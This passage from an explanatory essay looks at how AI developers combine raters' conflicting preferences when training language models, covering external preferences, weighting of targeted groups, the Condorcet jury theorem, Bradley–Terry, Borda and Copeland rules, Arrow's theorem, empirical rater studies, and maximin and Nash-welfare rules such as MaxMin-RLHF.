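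If nobody's job were at risk, the filter would leave each person with 1 point, perhaps for the small pleasure of reading her own opinion. This is a poor basis for choosing a political answer. The people with the clearest personal interest are undecided voters who want help choosing. They want an accurate and useful answer, which isn't the same as wanting either side to win.

It is also hard to separate personal preferences from external ones. Chang notes that Dworkin never specifies what counts as a "good". If the satisfaction of an external preference counts, every external preference is also personal. For example, one of the sixty could say that she enjoys living among people who know the truth about party X. Chang draws a more workable line for pornography. A person's wish not to encounter it counts, whatever her moral reasons, but her wish that nobody else see it does not. By the same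 reasoning, a user's wish not to find insults on her own screen would count.

Harsanyi's narrower exclusion avoids most of this trouble, because it keeps a voter's concern for democracy and removes only the pleasure in the insult. However, raters' comparisons don't reveal motives. A rater who fears for free elections and one who enjoys humiliating party members both pick answer 1. Dworkin noticed that votes in elections likewise don't show which preferences lie behind them. He proposed giving people rights against the decisions most likely to come from external preferences. A developer could do something similar by ruling out gratuitous insults in advance. This wouldn't help much with the word "fascist", which people want the model to use for good reasons as well as bad ones.

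### Giving more weight to the people described

A developer could instead keep everyone's preferences and give extra weight to those of the people an answer is about. Researchers first tried this with systems that detect offensive social media posts, where raters score posts rather than a model's answers.

In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) tried to estimate what a targeted group thinks of a post that few of its members have rated. In their data, five people scored each post from 0 (not at all offensive) to 4 (very offensive), and the raters also answered questions about their backgrounds and online experiences. One part of the system learned to predict each person's score from the text and those answers. Another part predicted which groups the post targeted. In a check of 100 posts, this second part named exactly the right groups 58 per cent of the time and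 at least some of them 81 per cent.

Together, the two parts predicted the scores that members of the targeted group would give. The average error in predicting the group's mean score was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a system given no information about the raters. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using these predictions to find posts on which the group probably disagrees with the majority, so that a person can review them. They warn that the predictions are no substitute for including more members of the group among the raters.

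*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets whoever runs it decide what kinds of raters count. A moderator fills twelve jury seats by race, gender and political affiliation. The system then draws matching raters from its data, predicts how each would score a comment and averages the predictions. It repeats this with 100 juries of the same composition and takes the median of the averages. The composition can also vary by subject, with more women on the jury for comments about women.

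Researchers analysed juries designed by sixteen moderators of online communities. On average, the share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool of raters, and the juries changed the verdict on about 14 per cent of comments. These comments tended to be more divisive. Pairs of raters disagreed about them 46 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the other comments.

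Each juror still counts equally, so the power lies with whoever chooses the jury. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone who picks racist jurors will get racist verdicts. They recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries so that people can challenge it, but the organisations still choose the jurors.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared targeted groups with outsiders more directly. It collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, half from members of the group discussed and half from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts. Outsiders were more likely overall to call a post toxic, particularly when it was about women, black people or LGBTQ people, but they more often missed harm that members saw in posts about Asian people. Giving a targeted group's ratings more weight can therefore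 mean fewer restrictions, and a developer who assumed that minorities always want more protection would often get their preferences wrong.

Predicting individual raters' views doesn't always help with the hardest cases. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied posts that raters labelled hateful, offensive or neither. About 43 per cent of disagreement concerned the line between hateful and offensive. A system trained on majority labels was right about 80 per cent of the time when raters agreed and 58 per cent when they didn't. Modelling each rater separately widened that gap from 22 to 28 points. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers need to change how they collect ratings, because corrections made afterwards come too late.

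### Who belongs to the group, and who speaks for it

Giving a group's preferences extra weight is easiest to justify when its members largely agree, but often they don't. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked black people, LGBTQ people and women about posts containing slurs that some members of their own groups have reclaimed as friendly or proud terms. Agreement within the three groups ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Only 21 people completed the task, and the researchers recruited them through networks for people in AI, so the figures may not hold for the wider groups. They do show that a developer would learn little about a group's views by asking one member.

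Larger datasets show the same pattern. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, found that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in how people rated the same text. Two people from the same group were at most 3.1 percentage points more likely to agree than two people from different groups. However, knowing raters' backgrounds did help to predict a group's average view, because differences between individuals largely cancel out in an average, while a small difference that most members share remains.

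This is a reason to ask many members of a group rather than appoint a representative. But even an accurate average can hide disagreement within the group. If half of its members find a word affectionate and half find it degrading, the average describes neither half. Giving the group extra weight would then increase the influence of both halves, and the developer still wouldn't know which to follow.

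With Party X, the developer must also decide whom the answer is about. Suppose ten of the forty are party members and the developer counts each of them four times. The forty now have 70 votes against 60, so answer 2 wins. But suppose ten of the sixty belong to an ethnic group that the party wants to expel. A statement that the party isn't fascist concerns them too, since they may see it as an assurance that they have nothing to fear. If the developer also counts each of them four times, the sixty have 90 votes against 70, and answer 1 wins again.

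Fleisig and colleagues admit that their method may struggle when a text involves conflicting perspectives from several groups. Most contested political statements do. The method works better for an insult aimed at one group, where outsiders have little at stake beyond wanting to say it or hear it.

### Separating facts from moral judgments

When a targeted group's ratings count because its members know more about the harm, the ratings are evidence rather than votes. A developer could try to settle as much of a contested answer as possible with evidence and use preferences only for the rest.

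Whether party X's leaders have called for an end to elections is a factual question, and so is whether the party funds an armed group. Speeches, financial accounts and court records can settle such questions, or at least make one answer much more likely. They can't fully settle whether the party is fascist, because people use the word to condemn a party as well as to describe it.

People's preferences also mix the two kinds of question. Harsanyi describes a man with pneumonia who asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. His informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts, is for medicine A. Harsanyi would count informed preferences. Suppose thirty of the sixty prefer answer 1 only because they believe a false report that party X plans to cancel the next election. Correcting the report could leave answer 1 with thirty supporters and answer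 2 with seventy.

This is a good reason to check the facts before asking raters for a verdict, but a weaker reason to guess what they would have said and count that instead. Harsanyi concedes that anyone who works out another person's informed preferences has to rely on her own best information, which may be wrong. A developer with its own view of party X could easily conclude that better-informed raters would share it.

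### When a majority is evidence of the truth

The Condorcet jury theorem applies to votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that there is an odd number of voters, at least three, that each has the same probability of being right, and that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If that probability is more than one half but less than 1, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

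With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

If voters judge independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among five of them is right about 68 per cent of the time, and among 101 about 98 per cent. But if each is right only 40 per cent of the time, larger groups do worse. A majority vote is then right about 35 per cent of the time with three voters and about 2 per cent with 101.

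Under the theorem's assumptions, even a modest majority can be overwhelming evidence. If everyone is right 60 per cent of the time, each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 1.5. If 100 people split sixty to forty between two answers that started out equally likely, the margin of twenty votes makes the odds 1.5²⁰ to 1, or about 3,300 to 1, that the sixty are right. Nobody should be that confident about a disputed fact because of a 60 to 40 poll, so the assumptions must usually be false.

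Independence is probably the weakest of them. Suppose fifty of the sixty are repeating what they heard on one television programme. Together they add roughly one opinion, so the real split is about eleven to forty and the evidence favours the minority. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that feedback from diverse people makes a group less likely to miss something important. Diversity also makes it less likely that everyone will make the same mistake. If one company hires and trains all the raters and gives them the same instructions, they may share many mistakes.

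A knowledgeable minority can be more reliable than the majority even when everyone judges independently. Suppose a specialist in party finance is right 90 per cent of the time about whether a party funds an armed group, and other people are right 60 per cent of the time. A vote from her multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 9, while a vote from anyone else multiplies them by 1.5. If five people disagreed with her, their votes together would multiply the odds by only about 7.6, so she would still be more likely to be right, but six would outweigh her. The ideal weight for a vote is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the voter's probability of being right, which makes hers worth about 5.4 ordinary votes.

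Conitzer and colleagues mention weighted voting of this kind as a possible departure from treating all raters alike. It requires a way to tell how accurate people are. A developer can test the specialist on earlier cases that courts or auditors have since resolved, but has no such test for contested statements.

### Whether moral claims can be true

Some philosophers think that moral claims can be true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, the jury theorem could apply to "Eating meat is wrong" just as it does to a claim about party funding. A large majority's view would be good evidence if people were better than chance at moral questions and formed their views independently. Both conditions are doubtful. People learn much of their morality from the same families, schools and religions, and majorities often benefit from the practices they are judging. Where most voters lived off slavery,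 their agreement that it was acceptable would have been very weak evidence that it was.

If moral claims can be true, a minority could also know better than the majority. People harmed by a practice may notice features of it that others overlook. But we can't measure their moral accuracy as we can measure the specialist's accuracy, and people on every side of a dispute think they see more clearly than their opponents. A developer who gave extra votes to moral experts would first have to decide which moral views were correct.

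Other philosophers think moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false. On that view, a vote on whether eating meat is wrong can show what people approve of, but there is no further fact to discover. The case for following the majority has to rest on fairness or welfare instead. A third position is that moral claims are true only relative to a community's standards. The majority's view could then be good evidence of those standards, but the developer of a model used in many countries would have to decide whose standards to apply.

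None of these positions affects the factual parts of the question. Whether fish feel pain doesn't depend on the nature of morality, and someone who thinks fish don't feel pain may change her mind about eating them when she sees the evidence. Even if moral truths exist, Waldron's question about why a company's employees should decide still needs an answer.

### Preferences as the wrong standard

All these proposals start from people's preferences and then correct, weight or exclude some of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), argue that preferences are the wrong target. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another, but not the values behind the ranking. One rater may choose answer 1 out of concern for honesty, and another out of loyalty to a rival party. Some values may also be impossible to measure on a single scale, so scoring how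 strongly a person prefers an answer can imply a comparison she never made. And under the standard theory of rational choice, preferences have to be consistent but not acceptable, so the 95 users who enjoy seeing a religion insulted can meet its standard.

Neuman takes a more moderate position. He treats preferences as evidence about how a model should behave, but not as the final standard. He notes that people can adapt their preferences to oppressive conditions. A group that has lived with insults for generations may have stopped objecting to them. If its members then gave an insulting answer a mild score, giving their scores more weight or surveying more of them would not correct it.

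Harsanyi would object to moving away from preferences. He argues that judging an adult's life by anyone else's values is an imposition, and that nobody has good grounds for thinking those values serve her interests better than her own informed preferences do. This argument is persuasive for decisions about her own life, such as a gifted student's choice to become a historian instead of a mathematician, but it gives much weaker support for letting her preferences determine what a model tells her neighbours about a political party.

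Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a model should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. We already judge some people this way. A librarian who hides books she dislikes is doing her job badly, even if most of the town dislikes them too. But people would bring their preferences to the negotiation, so we would still have to decide how much each person's should count. The sixty and the forty could probably agree that an assistant mustn't invent quotations from party X's leaders, but they would find it much harder to agree on whether its job includes telling voters which parties are fascist.

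## What current training does to minority preferences

Developers who train on raters' comparisons rarely decide how much weight to give the majority and the minority. The formula that turns comparisons into scores determines each group's influence, and steps that look purely technical, such as cleaning up conflicting labels before training, can change that influence considerably.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the Borda rule

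The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). The difference between two answers' scores then predicts the share of people who prefer one to the other:

*P*(*y* preferred to *y′*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y′*))))

Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of one point predicts 73 per cent support, and a lead of two points predicts 88 per cent. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

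If raters share a standard and sometimes misjudge it, this is a sensible way to recover the standard. Halpern and colleagues explain that when raters don't share a standard, the fitted scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda rule. This result assumes that the developer knows exactly what fraction of the population prefers each answer to each of the others, and can score every answer independently.

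The proof is short. Raising one answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every other answer. The fit stops improving only when the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the answers it might face, equals its actual average win rate. The actual average is its Borda score, so at the best fit:

Borda(*y*) = average over *z* of 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))))

Here *z* runs over all the answers, and an answer's comparison with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side increases with *r*(*y*), so an answer with a higher Borda score also has a higher fitted score.

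In the original table, the sixty rank the answers 1, 3, 2 and the forty rank them 2, 3, 1, so every pair splits 60 to 40. The best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for answer 1 ("Party X is fascist"), 0 for answer 3 (the neutral answer) and −0.27 for answer 2 ("Party X is not fascist"). These scores imply that 57 per cent of people prefer answer 1 to answer 3 and 63 per cent prefer answer 1 to answer 2. The true figure for both pairs is 60 per cent, which is the average of the two predictions.

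These scores are close together, and the forty still have a visible effect on them. They can lose most of it in the next step, when the developer trains the language model towards high-scoring answers. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(*βr*), where *β* is larger the harder the developer pushes. Suppose the model originally gave the three answers equally often. With *β* at 1, it would give answer 1 about 43 per cent of the time and answer 2 about 25 per cent. With *β* at 10 and the same split among raters, the figures would be 93 per cent and 0.4 per cent, so the answer that forty per cent of raters like best would almost disappear. Halpern and colleagues discuss this narrowing as "preference collapse".

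### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

When several raters have judged the same pair, many developers keep only the majority's verdict before fitting the reward model. This changes the voting rule, even if the aim is only to remove noise. Each answer's win rate in a pair becomes either 0 or 100 per cent, so its average win rate is the share of pairwise majority contests it wins. Ranking answers by the number of these contests they win is called the Copeland rule.

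The two rules can select different answers for the same hundred users. In the earlier case where the forty ranked the neutral answer first and answer 1 last, the Borda rule selected the neutral answer, which won 70 per cent of its comparisons, while answer 1 won 60 per cent. With majority labels, answer 1 comes first because it wins both of its comparisons, and a 60 to 40 win counts the same as a 99 to 1 win.

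The effect depends on how many people judge each pair. Condorcet's theorem applies again. If the population splits 60 to 40, a panel of three sides with the larger group about 65 per cent of the time, and a panel of 101 almost always does. So if the developer keeps only the majority verdict, collecting more opinions on each pair leaves less of the minority's view in the labels. In 2022, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most comparisons, so labels from contractors with minority views survived.

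Compromise answers do better under Borda, which favours answers that do reasonably well against many alternatives over those with narrower support. Critics complain that this rewards blandness. But an answer that is everybody's second choice doesn't always win. In the original table, the neutral answer wins only 50 per cent of its comparisons and loses to answer 1.

That gives the forty a reason to misreport their preferences. If they pretend to like the neutral answer best, it wins, and each of them gets 5 points instead of 1. The sixty can respond by pretending to like the neutral answer least, which makes answer 1 win again.

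### Three answers and Arrow's theorem

Mishra gives an example in which the choice of rule matters even more. People rank three answers as follows:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | a | b | c |
| 45% | b | c | a |
| 25% | c | a | b |

If the answer with the most first choices wins, *b* wins with 45 per cent. The Borda rule also selects *b*, which wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average, against 47.5 for *c* and 42.5 for *a*. But if the developer eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices, *c*, its supporters move to *a*, which then beats *b* by 55 to 45. Mishra's text mistakenly gives *a* as the first-choice winner and *b* as the elimination winner, but he is right that the winners differ.

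When the answers are compared in pairs, 55 per cent prefer *a* to *b*, 75 per cent prefer *b* to *c*, and 70 per cent prefer *c* to *a*. Each answer wins one comparison and loses one, so the Copeland rule produces a three-way tie, and a developer who wanted to follow the majority would have to choose between conflicting majorities. A reward model fitted equally to those three majority labels would give the answers equal scores, and further training would leave the language model with whatever leaning it already had.

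Arrow's theorem says that no voting rule avoids every difficulty of this kind. When there are at least three options, no rule for turning people's rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works for every combination of individual rankings.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
3. The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
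4. The collective ranking is consistent, so if it puts *a* above *b* and *b* above *c*, it puts *a* above *c*.
5. No single person's preferences always prevail.

Mishra infers that no unique voting rule lets a developer train a model while respecting democratic norms. That is true if democratic norms include all five conditions, but a rule can treat every rater equally and break only one of them. Pairwise majority voting breaks the fourth, and the Borda count breaks the third, independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Mishra's example, most people prefer *a* to *b*, and *a* wins when *c* is not an option. Adding *c* makes *b* the Borda winner, although nobody has changed their mind about *a* and *b*.

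This is a more serious fault in training a language model than in an election. A ballot has a fixed list of candidates, but the answers that raters compare are usually drafts from a model, and some may say nearly the same thing. If the forty rank the neutral answer first, and the drafts include four versions of answer 1 instead of one, the neutral answer's win rate falls from 70 to 52 per cent. Each version of answer 1 wins 54 per cent if people are evenly split between the versions, so the accusation now comes first.

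Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. It needs a measure of how similar two answers are, and people on opposite sides of a political dispute may disagree about that. For example, the party's members might see "X has fascist tendencies" as a paraphrase of answer 1, while its opponents might see it as a much milder claim.

Minority preferences can also be missing from the drafts that raters choose between. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested 21 language models against people's preferences in five countries and found that all the models' responses matched the same 41 per cent of those preferences. If all the drafts come from models like these, a rater with other preferences can only choose the answer she dislikes least, and no voting rule can select the one she would have liked.

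Real reward models also can't score each answer independently. One set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons, and the most common kinds of comparison influence them most, which is why such a model can contradict a unanimous preference, as noted earlier. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* adds that, when the score is a weighted sum of features, the standard method can also miss a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even if the model could represent that ranking. A method based on the Copeland rule avoids both failures, but it would follow majorities more closely, which isn't necessarily what the forty need.

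### Strength of preference

None of these rules accounts for how much people care. If every number for the forty in the original table is doubled, answer 2 gets the highest total, but nobody's ranking changes, so the Borda and Copeland results stay the same. This problem came up in OpenAI's grant programme on public input to AI. In each session, one team found a small group who felt strongly that it was always wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. Majority voting repeatedly produced outcomes that this group strongly disagreed with.

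Choices carry some information about the strength of a preference if people are inconsistent. Someone who slightly prefers answer 1 may sometimes pick answer 2, while someone who strongly prefers answer 1 almost never will. But choices barely distinguish a strong preference from an even stronger one. Suppose each of the forty prefers answer 2 by 5 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, and so picks it 99.3 per cent of the time. Doubling the strength to 10 points raises answer 2's overall support by only about a quarter of a percentage point. A developer would need an enormous number of comparisons to detect that difference.

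Halpern and colleagues report how much this can reduce total welfare. They divide the highest total welfare available by the total from the chosen answer, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. For the Borda winner, this ratio grows at least in proportion to *η*, a number that is higher the more reliably people pick the answer they prefer. No rule that gets one comparison from each person can keep the ratio below about half of *η*. A different rule, such as the maximal lottery, which picks answers at random with calculated probabilities, can therefore reduce the loss but can't remove it.

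Asking each person more than one question would help distinguish indifference from disagreement. If a population splits evenly on a single comparison, everyone might be indifferent, or two halves might strongly disagree. If asked again, indifferent people would often switch, while committed people would repeat their answers. Under certain mathematical conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in the population. How long people take to choose can also indicate how much they care. Most training data combines everyone's comparisons without using multiple answers from the same person or response times.

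### Less than a proportional share

A minority of forty per cent might settle for getting its way on forty per cent of disputed questions. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) proved that one method of blending everyone's preferences gives the minority less than that. The method is a proposal for deciding what self-driving cars should do in unavoidable accidents. It represents each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of the outcome, such as the ages of the people at risk, and then averages the lists.

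Each group's list can be pictured as an arrow. The wider the angle between two groups' arrows, the more often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree on half of all pairs of outcomes, and at 180 degrees on all of them. The average of the two lists points between the arrows, closer to the majority's. The share of disputed cases decided the minority's way is the angle between the average and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

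For a minority of 40 per cent, that share is about 37 per cent when the arrows are 90 degrees apart, 26 per cent at 150 degrees and 11 per cent at 170 degrees. When the groups want nearly opposite things, the minority's arrow mostly shortens the majority's instead of turning it, so the minority gets the smallest share when it disagrees with the majority most often.

It does even worse if people report their preferences strategically. Suppose the forty exaggerate by reporting an arrow at a right angle to the sixty's true arrow. The sixty can lean about 42 degrees the other way, which cancels the exaggeration and makes the average point where they wanted. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case whenever there is a pure equilibrium, meaning a pair of definite reports that neither group can improve on. With a 60 to 40 split, an equilibrium exists if the true arrows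 are less than about 138 degrees apart. Beyond that, at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

The proof assumes that everyone within a group has identical preferences. Its first result probably carries over to language models better than its second. A reward model that fits one set of weights to everybody's comparisons does something similar to averaging, so a divided population could produce the same kind of shortfall. But paid raters usually don't know what other raters have said and have little reason to exaggerate. An organised campaign by users who rate a model's answers would be closer to the strategic case.

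Some obvious fixes create problems of their own. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes an individual's reason to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Following one person picked at random would give a minority of forty in a hundred its way forty per cent of the time, but it would ignore everyone else each time.

### What happened with real raters

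*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure these effects. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often on subjects they considered controversial, and scored the replies from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a small group chose one model for everyone.

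In the American sample, letting 100 white people choose seemed to give the whole population slightly better results on average than letting a representative group of 100 choose, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who checked only the average would have thought the all-white group was better.

The most popular model was the favourite only 45 per cent of the time when Americans saw it beside three others, so a model can have the winning score without majority support. The figure doesn't measure moral disagreement, because some of the differences came from formatting and refusals to answer. The models are also long out of date.

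In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and black participants rated them as 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did.

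The researchers then trained seven small models on different groups' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 percentage points. Using liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or white participants' instead of black participants', raised emotional awareness by about 5 points. The choice of raters therefore has a modest but measurable effect. Members of the same group also disagreed a good deal.

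The way the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference. About three people had rated each answer, and the team tried five ways of combining their toxicity ratings:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

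Training on every rating reduced toxicity 53 per cent more than training on the majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Having about three times as many ratings could explain part of the advantage, but not why averaging, which leaves only one rating per answer, did almost as well. One person's strong objection still changes an average, though it may not change a majority label. In a separate test, a five-point scale reduced toxicity 22 per cent more than a yes-or-no rating, which also suggests that strength of opinion is worth recording.

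However, a model can become less toxic without being fair to a minority. Another language model judged the results, and although its judgements matched those of human experts 85 per cent of the time, it applied one standard to everyone. Participants who thought the original answers were harmless may not have wanted them changed. If so, the method that reduced toxicity most would also have overridden their preferences most.

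OpenAI has tried collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to rate criteria for what a good answer should do or avoid on a scale from −10 to 10. One version of the data keeps all the usable criteria, including conflicting ones. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria, and the researchers acknowledge that this version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives".

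One prompt came from a parent who wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short list required the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent whose religion teaches otherwise would get an answer that contradicts the beliefs she wanted help explaining. The short list hides a disagreement, whether or not the crowd was right about the moral question.

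The team also combined people's rankings by averaging each answer's position, which amounts to the Borda rule. In a follow-up study, scores from the criteria matched this combined ranking on about three-quarters of pairs of answers, but an individual's choice only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

### When raters mostly agree

A developer might reply that this matters little because raters agree about most answers. If everyone ranks the answers the same way, Borda, Copeland and elimination voting all choose the same one, and there is no minority to override. A single score is then an easy and accurate way to summarize the raters' preferences.

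The reply is partly right, and it applies to many disagreements too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large collections of comparisons in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Raters' preferences diverged on 39 per cent of pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other. In the samples of these cases that the researchers read, length was the most common cause, playing a part in about four in ten. Others involved formatting or unclear requests. Someone who gets a longer answer than she wanted can ask for a shorter one, so resolving a disagreement about length doesn't require a theory of minority rights.

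But the first collection also contained many disagreements about when and how a model should refuse. For example, one answer said that physically disciplining a pet is never acceptable, and another listed acceptable ways to do it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) similarly found that disagreements between the public's rankings and OpenAI's written rules clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. In Ali and colleagues' study of gender prompts, ratings differed in 85 per cent of cases, although this counts even a one-point difference on a five-point scale.

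The minority can therefore be poorly served even when average agreement is high. If the remaining disagreements are concentrated in a few subjects, the same people may lose on most of the questions they care about while agreeing with everyone else about recipes and computer code.

A developer could use a single score where people agree and another method where they don't, but ordinary reward models don't distinguish the two cases well. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model trained on combined ratings gave two answers scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed which was better, and by 1.34 points when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Predicting a range of scores for each answer, instead of a single number, made it easier to identify the pairs that raters disagreed on.

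Newer training methods don't automatically solve this. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found that models trained to reason on tasks with checkable results were worse at predicting how people would split when opinions varied widely, while conventionally trained models got better at predicting the split when asked to reason step by step. Training a model to look for a single correct answer may make it poorly suited to questions where people disagree.

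### The rules that models choose themselves

Trained models also combine people's preferences when users ask them to, for instance to pick a restaurant for two. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models two people's ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. The main test used cases where the option with the highest total rating was not the best one for the less satisfied person. In one case, one person rated option C 1 and the other rated it 9, while both rated option D 4. When told to choose a reasonable method themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

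When not told how to weigh the two people's preferences, the models made a recommendation at least 93 per cent of the time, usually without first asking. With randomly generated ratings, GPT chose the option with the highest total in 95.5 per cent of its recommendations, Qwen in 59.2 per cent and Claude in 43.9 per cent. With real film ratings, GPT's figure dropped to 55.6 per cent and Claude's to 26.9, while Qwen's hardly changed. Repeating the same request changed the recommendation in 8 to 20 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

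The models could apply either rule perfectly when told which to use, so the variation didn't come from errors in arithmetic. The test involved only two people, so it can't show how a model would treat a minority of forty. Still, a developer can't assume that a model will combine its users' preferences by the rule that shaped its training, or that it will use the same rule each time. An explicit instruction made a large difference. When users said that the trade-off was theirs to decide, the models almost always set out the competing options and asked which method the users preferred.

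## Rules that put the worst-off first

In one case from Du's test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose an option that was better for the less satisfied person over the one with the higher total. That choice fits the maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst-off person or group fares best. Maximin is one of several rules that limit how far a high total can make up for leaving some people badly off.

### Maximin, the product rule and harm limits

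For the hundred users, maximin selects the neutral answer, since answer 1 ("Party X is fascist") and answer 2 ("Party X is not fascist") each leave some people with a value of 1. It would select the same answer if only one person in the hundred disliked answer 1, because the rule ignores how many people are worst off.

The product rule, also known as Nash welfare, multiplies people's values instead of adding them. For answer 1, that means multiplying sixty tens and forty ones. The products are enormous, so it is easier to add the logarithms of the values, which ranks the answers in the same order.

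| Answer | Total | Lowest value | Sum of natural logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1) "Party X is fascist" | 640 | 1 | 138 |
| (2) "Party X is not fascist" | 460 | 1 | 92 |
| (3) Neutral | 500 | 5 | 161 |

The product rule therefore selects the neutral answer too. Under this rule, raising one person from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 5 to 10. People who are doing badly get priority, but a big enough gain for others can still outweigh their losses.

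A developer could also choose the answer with the highest total but rule out any that leaves someone below a fixed floor. With a floor of 2, only the neutral answer is acceptable. With a floor of 1, all three answers are acceptable and answer 1 wins.

These rules give different results when the neutral answer is less attractive. Suppose it is worth the same to everyone. The sum selects it only if that value is above 6.4, the product rule if it is above about 4, and maximin if it is above 1. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use a formula that covers all three rules:

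*W* = (average of *u*^(1 − *α*))^(1/(1 − *α*))

Here *u* is each person's value, and the developer sets *α* higher the more they want to avoid inequality. When *α* is 0, *W* is the ordinary average. As *α* approaches 1, the formula ranks answers as the product rule does, and as *α* grows without limit, *W* approaches the lowest individual value. With the original table, the neutral answer starts to score higher than answer 1 when *α* reaches about 0.6.

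### The moral views behind the rules

Much of maximin's appeal comes from the work of the political philosopher John Rawls. His difference principle allows inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society as much as possible. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that Rawls meant it for the distribution of income and wealth and for organisations that give some people authority over others. Using it to choose an answer about party X extends it considerably. Rawls's least advantaged people have poor prospects in life, but the worst-off person here is whoever gets least from the answer, even if she is wealthy.

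The product rule expresses the idea that a fair outcome is one people could agree on. Moore, Choi and Levine call this a contractualist approach in *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024). The rule comes from bargaining theory, where each person compares a proposal with what she would get if the talks failed. The product rule also avoids the problem of units in Harsanyi's argument. Doubling every number for the forty changes the winner under the sum but not under the product rule, because it multiplies all three products by the same factor.

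However, the product rule needs a meaningful zero. If we add 10 to every number in the table, answer 1 wins again, although nobody's gain or loss from switching answers has changed. A developer would have to decide what counts as getting nothing from an answer, and raters' comparisons don't reveal that. In support of the rule, *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) cites a result by Mandal and Gan that, among several common measures of fairness, including the lowest value, only Nash welfare satisfies all of a set of natural conditions.

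Supporters of a harm limit think total welfare matters, but that nobody should have to bear more than a certain loss for its sake. The limit resembles a right, but it depends on the size of the loss, not its kind. A party member who loses her job and a reader who is merely furious get the same protection if their losses are scored as equal.

### Training a model for its worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built maximin into the training of language models. Their method has three steps:

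1. Start with a separate reward model for each of a chosen number of groups, and assign each rater to the one that best predicts her comparisons.
2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons of its own raters, then reassign the raters, and repeat until the groups settle.
3. Find the group whose reward model gives the language model's answers the lowest average score, and adjust the language model to raise that score. Then check again which group is lowest.

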